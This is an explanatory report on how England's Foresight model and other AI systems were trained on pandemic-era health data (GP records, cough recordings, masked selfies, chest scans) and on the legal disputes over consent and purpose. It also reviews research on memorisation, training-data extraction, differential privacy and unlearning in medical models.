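The group supported studies of atrial fibrillation care before and after the pandemic, of stroke and dementia after COVID-19, of heart attack care for people with kidney disease and frailty, and of screening for people with severe mental illness. It opposed studies of emergency visits for dental problems, of prescribing to stroke survivors, of aortic disease, and of hospital use in the last year of life. The distinction between the two sets of studies is not obvious, and two members would have supported the dental and aortic studies,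 as well as the prescribing study if its link to COVID-19 were made clearer.

The vote is fair evidence that the consortium's board applied the COVID-19 limit more loosely than NHS England's advisers did, but it covers only eight projects, all from the end of the programme. In a letter of 29 June, medConfidential (2025) alleged that all of the 100 or more earlier projects had received GP data without review by the GPs' group. In a complaint a week later, it accepted that some of the 2020 projects had not involved GP data. HDR UK denies wrongdoing, as medConfidential acknowledged in the letter.

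The advisers also asked whether any of the eight projects would use AI. They wanted the controllers to know what would happen to any model after its project ended. They warned that the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed, so other researchers might struggle to repeat the work.

### Whether the records were personal data

If the records were anonymous, the COVID-19 limit rested only on the health secretary's Directions and NHS England's contracts, not on data protection law. According to medConfidential's complaint, NHS England held that the project used no personal data because staff had replaced the identifiers with codes and contracts restricted what researchers could do. The complaint adds that the public register still labels many releases as anonymised under a 2012 ICO code written for an earlier data protection law.

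This account comes from an opponent and does not fit well with NHS England's public statements. A spokesperson said that the doctors had asked NHS England to confirm that GDPR principles were being upheld, and that its data protection officer would review the project. If the GDPR did not apply, NHS England could simply have said so.

NHS England prepared the data for the Foresight researchers, and it also collects the names and NHS numbers behind GDPPR. The argument that the data were anonymous therefore fails for at least that step. The argument is reasonable for the researchers' own work, because data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. The researchers saw only codes, in a controlled environment, and NHS staff checked whatever left it.

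The data's anonymity is doubtful even for the researchers. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three or more times. The records omit her children's dates of birth but show when she was in hospital for each delivery, and that combination of dates is almost certainly unique. Anyone who knew the dates could find her and then read every other diagnosis attached to the same code. The ICO's guidance, which the complaint quotes, also treats pseudonymised data as personal. medConfidential writes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the ICO, the health department, HDR UK and the researchers who wrote the preprint now agree that Foresight's data was personal.

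Because officials classified Foresight as COVID-19 research, its training set could include patients who had registered the national data opt-out. medConfidential accepts that overriding the opt-out was legitimate for pandemic work, but asks what follows if Foresight was not pandemic work.

### The regulator and the preprint

Little is public about the ICO's view of the case. Someone asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and the ICO withheld part of what it held, according to an entry dated 26 September 2025 in its log of information requests (ICO, 2025). The Advisory Group for Data heard another update on 7 August 2025, but NHS England (2025) gave it in a confidential session and the minutes do not report its contents. Neither body appears to have published a finding on the project. In 2026 medConfidential wrote that the investigation report did not seem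 to be public.

medConfidential says that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access to the data, and that the preprint contradicts this. The centre's own announcement in 2025 also counts against HDR UK. It credited the centre's "rigorous approval processes" with making it possible for the researchers to work in the environment. That does not settle who was the controller in law, but it does suggest who was choosing the projects.

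Ellershaw's slides describe a planned test of Foresight's forecasts for about 1,500 diseases, over the year 2023 and over the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection. The team would measure discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks people who fall ill above those who do not, and calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk do fall ill. It would repeat these checks by age, sex and ethnicity. It also planned to compare Foresight with a much simpler statistical model that ignores the order of events, to see whether using that order improved the forecasts.

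No results of that test have been released. medConfidential says the preprint contains none because the team had not asked NHS staff to check any for release before the pause cut off its access. If so, the safeguard worked as designed, since nothing left the environment unchecked, but the ministers who praised the model in May 2025 had no published evidence that it worked. Sudlow, whose 2024 review urged the government to open GDPPR to other diseases, co-wrote the preprint, according to medConfidential.

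*Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes a model that simulates patients' futures in much the same way as Foresight, using a pool of American records called Epic Cosmos. It has 4.3 billion weights, about 18 times as many as Foresight. When predicting deaths among adults in hospices, hospitals and outpatient care, it scored between 0.821 and 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Its developers still want tests of how well its forecasts work locally and across patient groups, and of whether they help in practice. The scores make it likely that Foresight, or a larger successor, could have produced useful forecasts for English patients. The pause therefore meant losing some benefit, though nobody can say how much.

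### A COVID-19 limit on a model of every disease

The researchers argue that Foresight was COVID-19 research. The pandemic disrupted care for almost every condition, and the 2020 Directions allowed work on how the pandemic had affected access to health services, even indirectly. A model of the whole population can in principle detect effects that a study of one disease would miss. Ellershaw's slides state several times that the data was available only for COVID-19 research, so the team was not hiding this limit. The model and its predictions stayed inside the environment, under the same agreement as the data, and NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the model's purpose as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic.

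The critics say the limit had become meaningless. medConfidential said the COVID-19 exception had "metastasized inside HDR into an everything exception". The best evidence for this is in the slides, where Ellershaw lists three aims: to predict the direct and indirect effects of COVID-19, to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data at scale, and to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data for all patients. The poster's suggested applications, such as forecasting demand and imitating clinical trials, are not specific to COVID-19 either.

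The evaluation plan also suggests that Foresight was a general forecaster, since it involved predicting everyone's diseases in 2023 and checking the results. The forecasts for the 30 days after infection are easier to defend as COVID-19 research. To measure the pandemic's indirect effects, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Foresight might have helped with that if, for instance, the team had trained a version on records from before 2020, used it to forecast the following years, and treated the gap between forecast and reality as a rough estimate of those effects.

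Advisers can ask whether an ordinary study's research question is about COVID-19, though the June 2025 vote shows that they may disagree on the answer. That test is hard to apply to Foresight, which has no single research question. It needs to learn about asthma and heart failure to predict how an infected patient will fare, and it can then predict those conditions in people who were never infected. Training adjusts all the weights together, so the team could not have built a COVID-19 part of the model separately.

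A limit on training data therefore does little to restrict what such a model can do. NHS England could instead have limited how people used the model. NHS England's staff already checked every result before release, and an agreement could have required them to release only forecasts about infection or disruption to care. That would have kept the COVID-19 promise in practice, but only for as long as officials enforced it, and a later Direction could have lifted the limit. The health service would then have had a ready-made model that could forecast every disease, built from records it had collected on a narrower promise.

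Foresight was closer to function creep than the reuse of GDPPR that ministers ordered in 2026. If Foresight really was COVID-19 research, the purpose never changed, but the consortium's own board decided that it qualified. A GP or patient could have learned of the decision only from a research centre's website, and the doctors' representatives contested it as soon as they found out.

The Directions of February 2026 cover people who agreed to share their GP records with a particular study. They do not solve the problem for Foresight, which was trained on data from tens of millions of people who had not agreed to share theirs. The team would need a new legal basis and NHS England's approval to restart Foresight as a general forecaster. medConfidential says the team has not submitted the project for approval.

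## Other pandemic data used to train AI

Foresight never left NHS England's secure environment, but anyone can download a set of AI models trained mostly on coughs and breaths that volunteers recorded between 2020 and 2022 to help detect COVID-19. This is the best-documented use of pandemic data for AI training, because the developers published the number of recordings, the terms of access and the weights. Hospital chest scans and photographs of masked faces also became training data, but their origins are harder to trace. GP records could also become training data through UK Biobank, whose data is already used to train models similar to Foresight. It is plausible that general-purpose chatbots were trained on pandemic data too, but there is no documented case.

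### Coughs recorded to detect COVID-19

In the spring of 2020 several research groups hoped that a phone could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough, which would have been cheaper and quicker than a swab. The University of Cambridge released an app, COVID-19 Sounds, that asked people to cough, breathe deeply, read a sentence aloud and report their medical history. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, collected coughs through a website called Coughvid. In March 2021 the UK's health security agency began a larger study that linked the recordings of 72,999 people to their COVID-19 test results.

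Screening for COVID-19 by sound largely failed. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), the main analysis of the British recordings, found no evidence that the classifiers worked better than asking people about their symptoms. The recordings were still useful for training other models. In *Towards Open Respiratory Acoustic Foundation Models*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined the three pandemic collections with hospital stethoscope recordings to train OPERA, a family of three general models of body sounds. The pandemic collections supplied about 92% of the 136,000 training clips.

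The team first turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each pitch is over time. Two of the models learned to tell whether two excerpts came from the same recording. The third learned to fill in a spectrogram after the software hid 70% of it. Neither method uses a diagnosis, so the training ignored whether anyone had COVID-19, even though that was the reason for collecting the recordings.

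The team then kept each model's weights fixed and trained one small extra layer for each of 19 tasks. Three tasks involved detecting COVID-19. Others included recognising chronic lung disease, telling smokers from non-smokers, guessing sex from a cough and estimating lung capacity. OPERA did better than models trained on general audio in 16 of the 19 tasks, and the team published OPERA's weights.

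| Collection | Purpose given to volunteers | Who can use the recordings | Clips in OPERA's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Sounds | Detecting COVID-19; research only | Academic institutions that sign an agreement; commercial use needs Cambridge's written consent | 77,471 |
| UK study | Detecting COVID-19; research only | Open edition: anyone. Full edition: approved applicants, including companies | 40,252 |
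| Coughvid | Detecting COVID-19 | Anyone | 7,179 |

### What the volunteers agreed to

University of Cambridge's *The Aims of the Study* told volunteers that the aim was to detect COVID-19. It also promised to use the data "solely for research purposes" and stated a hope of releasing it to other researchers. That permission is broad enough to cover training a model to detect smoking, which is unrelated to the study's aim.

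In *COVID-19 Sounds*, their 2021 paper on the dataset, Xia, Spathis and colleagues proposed a general-purpose model of respiratory sounds, which is what OPERA became. They also suggested using the recordings to develop systems that recognise a phone's owner by breath or cough, and to help voice assistants guess a user's age and sex. Those last two uses are hardly health research, and someone who coughed into a phone to help with the pandemic might well have objected to them. The volunteers had already handed over their recordings by the time the paper was published. According to the University of Cambridge's *COVID-19 Sounds App*, more than 300 institutions have received the data, and some of them study other diseases.

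The British study is the clearest warning. According to *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022), volunteers accepted a privacy statement that covered the linking of their test results and the reuse of their data by other researchers. The public appeal, reproduced in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Speak up and help beat coronavirus (COVID-19)*, included the words "for research purposes only". In October 2023, however, the agency published an open edition. *The UK COVID-19 Vocal Audio Dataset* (Coppock, Budd and colleagues) lists it under the Open Government Licence, which allows commercial use, so the research-only promise does not bind someone who downloads the files.

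The agency would say that the open edition is anonymous. It removed the spoken sentence and blurred or deleted personal details until every combination of them fitted at least three people. This is a better effort than most, but the open edition still contains the coughs, and the idea of unlocking a phone with a cough assumes that a cough can identify the person coughing. For now the risk looks small. In *Beyond Classification* (2026), a comparison of respiratory models, the best estimates of Coughvid volunteers' ages from their coughs were wrong by 9.6 years on average, compared with 10.3 for a guess that ignored the recordings. The coughs' anonymity depends on such models remaining bad at this.

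Volunteers could withdraw from the British study only by quoting the barcode of their COVID-19 test. When the study ended, the team replaced the barcodes with random codes. This protected privacy, but the team could no longer find the recordings of someone who wanted to withdraw.

Coughvid asked the least of its contributors. *The COUGHVID crowdsourcing dataset* (Orlandic, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2021) describes a principle of "one recording, one click", under which the site sent the audio to EPFL's server even if the visitor ignored the questionnaire that followed. The paper states that everyone gave informed consent, though a single click leaves little room to inform anyone. EPFL announced in *CoughVid app*, a news item from the collection period, that it would publish all the recordings, but someone who had recorded a cough months earlier could easily have missed it.

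All of this was done openly, and the British reuse comes close to authorised repurposing, since people accepted in advance that other researchers would use their data. Cambridge and EPFL announced their plans but did not ask the volunteers again. This case is milder than GDPPR because taking part was voluntary.

### What the reuse was worth, and where it went next

Recordings like these are hard to collect, and leaving them unused after the COVID-19 detector failed would have wasted the volunteers' effort. OPERA's gain from them is less certain. In *Towards Pre-training an Effective Respiratory Audio Foundation Model*, Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a general collection of sounds did better on respiratory tasks than models trained specifically on respiratory recordings. *Beyond Classification* also tested HeAR, a model trained on 313 million clips, more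 than 2,000 times as many as OPERA had. According to Zhang and colleagues, HeAR's clips came from YouTube videos, whose makers had made no promises about COVID-19 and had not volunteered for medical research.

OPERA has since become a component of other systems. *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (2025) describes AcuLa, a method for improving models of medical sound, and applies it to an OPERA model. A company needs Cambridge's written consent to use the COVID-19 Sounds recordings commercially, and a university that receives them must promise not to identify anyone. But someone who downloads OPERA's weights has signed no such agreement, although more than half of the clips used to train the model came from Cambridge's app. Cambridge researchers built both the dataset and the model, so the university was not evading anyone else's rules, but the same thing could happen with a dataset whose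 owner would have refused permission.

### Masked faces from social media

Masks made face recognition less accurate because it relies heavily on the nose and mouth. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best of 89 commercial algorithms failed to match about 5% of faces with digitally added masks to the right person, and that many otherwise competent ones failed on 20% to 50%. Developers wanted photographs of people in masks, and people were posting more and more of these photographs on social media.

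In May 2020 the technology news site CNET reported that researchers had published more than 1,200 masked selfies taken from Instagram. Researchers at Wuhan University had already gathered about 5,000 masked photographs of 525 public figures from the internet, and 90,000 unmasked ones of the same people. They presented the work as a response to the epidemic, because face recognition lets people open doors without touching a fingerprint reader.

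Unlike with the coughs, no health body collected this data and nobody made a promise about it. The people in the selfies had agreed only to Instagram's terms. Under the GDPR, a photograph remains personal data after someone posts it publicly, and using it to recognise a face is subject to the stricter rules on biometric data. The researchers released the images, so their collection is well documented, but it is much less clear which commercial systems were trained on them. Developers could instead draw masks on photographs they already held, as the Wuhan team also did for half a million images, but this still raises the question of permission for the original photographs.

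### Chest scans of unknown origin

Hospitals began sharing X-rays and CT scans of COVID-19 patients early in 2020, and within months researchers had trained hundreds of models to detect the disease from these images. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from the first nine months of 2020, screened them for relevance and quality, reviewed 62 in detail, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

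Much of the trouble came from how the datasets were assembled. People combined public collections and published them under new names, and others then combined these with one of the originals. Roberts and colleagues called the results "Frankenstein datasets". A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on scans from its training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Several teams also used X-rays of children aged one to five as their examples of ordinary pneumonia, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can score very well on such data by learning to tell a child's chest from an adult's.

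These failures date from 2020 and are weak evidence of what medical AI can do now. But they show that recording where data came from protects patients in another way besides preserving their privacy. Without those records, developers could not tell which scans were duplicates, and patients could not have found out which models had used their scans.

The UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) was better organised. NHS trusts sent scans with coded clinical details to a central store, which kept some back so that officials could test models on images the developers had never seen. Universities and companies had to apply for access, describe their project and accept an agreement. In principle, a firm that wanted to switch its project from COVID-19 to lung cancer would have to ask again, unlike people who had downloaded a Frankenstein dataset. The agreement controls the scans more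 firmly than what a model has learned from them. A model trained to spot COVID-19 in an X-ray has to learn what a healthy lung looks like, which is useful for almost any chest disease.

### Disease forecasting with UK Biobank

The February 2026 Directions may open another route to AI training, because UK Biobank has applied for GP records under them. Researchers already use UK Biobank data to train models that work much like Foresight. Delphi-2M, published in 2025, was trained on the health histories of about 400,000 participants to forecast more than 1,000 diseases. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller, related model trained on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants. It learned to predict diagnoses that had been hidden from each person's history. It has 2.2 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Foresight.

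GP data is already used in this work. Antal and colleagues used GP prescriptions to identify people whose depression had probably resisted treatment, by looking for repeated changes of antidepressant. They found that their model had learned, among other patterns, to favour diagnoses recorded in primary care. The latest diagnosis in the data dates from March 2020, so the model was trained on almost nothing from the pandemic itself.

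The access terms appear to allow the same thing with newly shared GP records. UK Biobank accepts applications from companies as well as universities for health-related research in the public interest, and the existence of these models shows that it counts training them as such research. The Directions do not limit that research to COVID-19. A team could therefore use participants' GP records to train the kind of general forecaster that caused so much trouble for Foresight, and it would have a far better claim to permission.

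That has not happened yet, and UK Biobank's freeze on new GP data is to last until it can check what researchers take off its platform. For those checks, someone will have to decide whether a researcher may take away a trained model's weights, which is awkward because weights are neither a table of results nor a copy of the records. Antal and colleagues list an analysis pipeline and some privacy-screened descriptions of the model's features as their public release, but not the model itself.

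### General-purpose chatbots

Nobody has published evidence that a company trained a general-purpose chatbot on restricted pandemic records such as GDPPR or contact tracing logs. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because developers rarely disclose their training data in detail. A stronger reason to doubt that it happened is that these records are held in closed systems, and copying them in bulk would require an approval or a breach.

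The nearest documented link uses data that is open or available on request. In *RA-QA*, Bertolino, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 11 collections of respiratory recordings into 9 million pairs of questions and answers, of which 8.1 million came from the British COVID-19 study. A question might ask whether the person coughing has asthma. They tested two general audio chatbots, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, on a sample of the questions without training them on the data, and found that skill with ordinary sounds did not reliably carry over to respiratory ones. They also trained a system that joined an OPERA model to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The pairs are public, and the obvious way to improve a chatbot that answers them badly is to train it on them. If a developer does this, a recording made to "help beat coronavirus" will have helped to build a commercial assistant,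 and the licence would probably allow it.

Leaked files, most obviously the UK Biobank files that appeared on GitHub, are another possible route into training data, but this is an inference, and nobody has shown that any model learned from them. Developers of language models collect public web pages and code in bulk, and GitHub is among their main sources of code, so some of the files may have entered training sets before anyone removed them. There is reason to doubt that much got through, because developers commonly filter out large tables of numbers, and the records carried codes in place of names. UK Biobank can have a file deleted from GitHub, but this does not remove copies that developers have already collected.

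## What training does to personal data

Deleting Anna Reid's record from a database does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Each patient's record changes many of the same weights very slightly, so after training on millions of records, no weight reflects hers alone, and nobody can look up her contribution and erase it.

Weights are also easier to share than records. Anyone who has the weights can copy them or train the model a little further to do a different job. Hospitals that cannot share records sometimes share weights instead, through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records, and a central server averages the copies' weights and sends the result back for another round. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained a model this way on intensive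 care records from three American health systems, and it did almost as well as a model trained on the pooled records. What a model learns from records can therefore leave a hospital even when a rule keeps the records inside. How much this matters to a patient depends on how much of the patient's record the weights hold.

### What makes a model memorise

A medical model has to learn from its patients, and learning alone does not leak their data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to distinguish learning from memorisation. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. If it flags the disease in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that person had tuberculosis in the training data, it has memorised the patient's data.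 Extraction means getting memorised details out of a model, usually by giving it the start of a record and seeing how it continues.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training text from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. The same year, Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, on hospital notes, but simple prompts recovered nothing meaningful about the patients. Both models were tiny by present standards, and later tests have produced both kinds of result.

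A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each repetition pushes the weights further towards reproducing it. Developers therefore remove duplicates. But Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that deduplication leaves near-copies in place. Medical notes contain many near-copies, because doctors often paste the last visit's note into the next one.

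Rare records are more exposed than common ones. A model learns from thousands of patients that people with asthma use inhalers, and leaving out any one of them changes little. If only one patient has a certain combination of illnesses, the model can reduce its training error on that patient only by storing something specific to them. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that models need some such memorisation to predict unusual cases well. If so, developers cannot remove it without making the model worse for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

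Larger models also have more capacity to memorise. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of Meditron, a medical language model. The version with 7 billion weights repeated at least 30 tokens in a row from the clinical guidelines in its training data in about 10% of tests, and the version with 70 billion did so in about 22%. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle and others, *Nature*, 2026) audited medical imaging models. According to a summary in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), it too found that larger models carried more risk, and that a small minority of patients bore most of it.

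### What tests on medical models found

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3, Meta's language model, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals. Given the opening of each record, the model reproduced 3,192 identifying details, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. The team read 200 of the outputs that overlapped most with the records and found 98 sensitive details that the usual definitions do not count as identifiers, such as diagnoses and family relationships. They had deliberately left the records identifiable, so the test does not show what the model would reveal after de-identification. But they also found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and de-identification relies on such software.

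Few attackers would have the opening of a patient's record. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what people with less information could learn. They trained a language model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 identifiable notes from 192 small American family practices, all about patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then gave the model different sets of facts about each patient and had it write a note from them. The table gives the model's scores for revealing diagnoses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

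| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor, practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

A relative might see the facts in the last row in an appointment reminder. With these facts, 96% of the generated notes repeated text from the patient's real notes, often from several visits. Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on similar patients who were not in the training set. With appointment details, the average score was 0.22 higher for patients in the training set. With public facts alone, the two groups' scores did not differ, so any success with those facts came from general patterns.

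The scores overstate what an attacker would get in practice, because they cover only the notes that mentioned the diagnosis (about a third for abortion and HIV). Also, more than a third of the copied text was standard wording that revealed nothing about anyone.

GDPPR contains codes and no free-text notes, so models trained on coded events are a closer comparison. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested such a model, trained on de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They counted a sensitive condition as revealed if it appeared in more than 30% of the futures the model generated for a patient. Given only a patient's age, the model revealed none. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions and was correct for 72% of them, but it missed nearly nine in ten patients who had such conditions.

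Much of that is ordinary medical inference. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. Other cases were harder to explain. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else on record, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. To test whether predictions came from general patterns or memorised records, the team changed a patient's age and left the rest of the record alone. A prediction based on a general pattern should survive a small change, while a memorised one might not. In the examples the team describes, predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages. That is reassuring, but it cannot rule out memorisation, because the test does not show what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without the patient's record.

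Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, used a cleaner test. They took the records of 228,508 patients from the same hospital and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. A person's health can't predict a random label, so a model that guesses it better than chance must have memorised something about that person. Their model scored 0.549 on patients it had trained on and 0.500 on others, a real but very weak effect. A second model, deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.000 on those patients, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

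The label result is only indirect evidence about models trained on ordinary records. The team also tested a matching model trained on the same patients' records without the labels. They took 300 patients with depression from its training set and 300 from outside it, and gave the model the shortest opening of each record that was unique among the training records. The model predicted depression in 16.4% of attempts for the patients it had trained on and 16.8% for the others. But the prompts were short, and many of the diagnoses came late in the record, possibly after the point where the model stopped generating.

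Memorisation can also harm patients without any attacker. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients in a dataset. They then compared predictions on a patient's later records between models that had trained on that patient's earlier records and models that had not. They did this with heart traces, chest X-rays and emergency department records. Most predictions barely differed, but a few differed by more than 70 percentage points, and some effects appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

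In a simulated deployment, models trained on patients' earlier records were more likely to miss a new illness when those patients returned. The number of missed diagnoses was modest. De-identification makes this problem harder to fix, because a hospital that has removed the names cannot easily tell which returning patients were in the training set.

### How coded records single out a person

In the earlier example from medConfidential, a mother's children's birthdays identify her because another woman is unlikely to share all of them. Suppose a woman gave birth in England on 3 March 2012, 19 August 2014 and 7 January 2019. Suppose also that 1,800 women gave birth on the first date, and that all of them had a second child within the following 1,500 days. On average, about one of the 1,800 would have had that child on 19 August 2014. If third births were spread out in the same way, the chance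 that another woman shares all three dates would be less than one in a thousand.

A former partner knows these dates, and so does anyone who has seen the children's birthday photographs online. Either could use them to find her other diagnoses, such as postnatal depression in 2015 or a positive HIV test in 2016, in a de-identified dataset.

A trained model usually holds less precise information than its dataset. Foresight's sequences mark the calendar year and the patient's age, and Stibbe and colleagues' model uses the time between events instead of dates. Many women gave birth in 2012, 2014 and 2019, so those years alone would not identify one of them, but adding a rare diagnosis could. Converting dates to years therefore protects typical patients much better than unusual ones, whose records a model is also most likely to memorise.

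Learning that someone was in a training set can be revealing, depending on who else was in it. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* points out that membership may be harmless if the data covers the general population, but it discloses that the person has cancer if the set contains only cancer patients.

### A mathematical limit on what training reveals

Tests can find only the leaks that someone thought to look for. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one person's data can affect the result. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one includes Anna Reid and the other does not. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

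P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The outputs here are trained models. S could be all the models that would predict depression for Reid. Under the formula, the probability of producing such a model with her data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ for rare failures of the bound. When ε is small, including her data has little effect on which models training is likely to produce.

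The bound limits how much an observer can learn from the model about whether Reid was in the data. Suppose δ is zero and the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that she was or was not. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the observer's certainty that she was included cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The ceiling is lower for an observer who starts out thinking there is only one chance in 1,000 that she was included.

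| ε | Highest certainty, starting from even odds | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

These are upper limits for the most exposed person and the best-informed observer. Stibbe and colleagues' large model had no such guarantee, yet its random labels were almost impossible to recover. An ε of 8 therefore means only that the guarantee no longer rules out an observer becoming nearly certain.

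Developers achieve differential privacy by capping how much any one example can change the model's weights and adding random noise, and both steps reduce accuracy. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), a model that assigns diagnosis codes scored 0.52 out of 1 without differential privacy and about 0.26 at an ε of 2. At an ε of 6, the best method reached 63% of the score without differential privacy.

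Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, under differential privacy from the start, with an ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests detected no memorised text, but that the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It answered 11% of questions correctly in a trivia test, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy on science topics of 40% for VaultGemma and 50% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also had a newer design, so privacy does not explain the whole gap.

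Privacy protection can reduce performance much less on a narrow task. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), the score for predicting deaths fell only from 0.898 to 0.896, although training took 4.1 times as long and a single measure can miss losses elsewhere. The starting model matters too. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) covers models that read chest X-rays. On one dataset, a model that started from random weights scored 76.5 out of 100 without privacy protection and 51.8 with an ε of at most 1. A model already trained on other chest X-rays scored 83.5 under the same limit. However, the privacy guarantee covers only the later training, so it does not protect the patients whose X-rays were used in the earlier training.

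A differential privacy guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. VaultGemma's protects each passage of 1,024 tokens and treats a passage that occurs twice as two units. A patient may have dozens of records that closely resemble one another. When Knolle and colleagues protected single records, they still found altered predictions on patients' later heart traces, even at an ε of 1. When they protected whole patients, at most two later records in the same dataset showed an effect at any setting they tried. To do this they kept only each patient's latest record, which made the models less accurate, though they expect better methods to recover some of the loss. A health service that promised differential privacy without naming the patient as the unit could be giving patients very little protection.

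### Removing a record after training

The surest way to remove Reid from a model is to retrain it without her. That would be practical occasionally for a model like Foresight, which took four days to train, but not for every person who asks. Developers can reduce the work by dividing the training set into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Each model then learns from fewer patients, which usually makes it less accurate. Retraining also requires the original data. A health service that deleted the records at the end of a project, as a promise of limited use might require, could no longer remove a patient this way.

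Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. A developer might briefly train the model to assign a lower probability to Reid's record, while also training it on other records so that it keeps its general ability. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on her record.

Such methods often suppress an answer without removing the information behind it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that language models still held, on average, 21% of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. When the researchers rounded each weight to four bits, a routine way of making a model smaller, the figure rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly undid it.

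Further training on new material does not reliably erase what a model has memorised either. Li and colleagues trained Meditron on medical exam questions and compared the passages it could reproduce before and after. The two versions shared between 50% and 87% of their memorised passages, depending on the source of the text and the length of the prompt. Those passages came from guidelines and journal abstracts, not from patients, but a hospital that adapts a model to a new purpose should not assume that the old training data is gone.

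It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked on health records. A model trained without Reid's records might still predict antidepressants for a woman of her age and history, so a correct prediction does not prove that her records still influence the model. The proper test is to compare it with a model trained without her records, but approximate unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Differential privacy reduces the problem by tightly limiting how much one person's data can influence the model, which leaves little to remove.

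### Evidence that the risk is small

Some recent large models memorise far less than their predecessors. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) compares how often the output of several generations of Google's models closely matches training text. The Gemini 2 family matched long passages much less often than earlier models, and the testers saw no personal information in the matches. Google ran the test itself and it covers general text, but it shows that memorisation need not grow with a model's ability.

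When a model of a given size is trained on more data, it can also store less of each record. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each example and relied more on general patterns. If the estimate holds for health records, Foresight's 243 million weights could store at most about 15 to 17 bits per patient, roughly enough to identify one code from its list of 40,000. The records contain well over 100 events per person, so on this estimate Foresight cannot have memorised most of them. By the same estimate, the model in which Stibbe and colleagues found weak memorisation could store about 780 bits per patient.

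An average doesn't show how a model divides its capacity among people. The model could store almost nothing about most people and a good deal about a few unusual ones, which is the pattern Knolle and others found in imaging models. A low average would therefore do little to reassure a patient with a rare disease.

A secure environment helps in a different way, by restricting access to the model. Every extraction test described here required querying the model many times or measuring the probabilities it gave. NHS England let only approved researchers use Foresight, and its staff checked what they took out. Those researchers could already see the coded records, so they could learn little from the model that they could not look up. VaultGemma's developers note that extraction is a much greater risk when anyone can download the weights.

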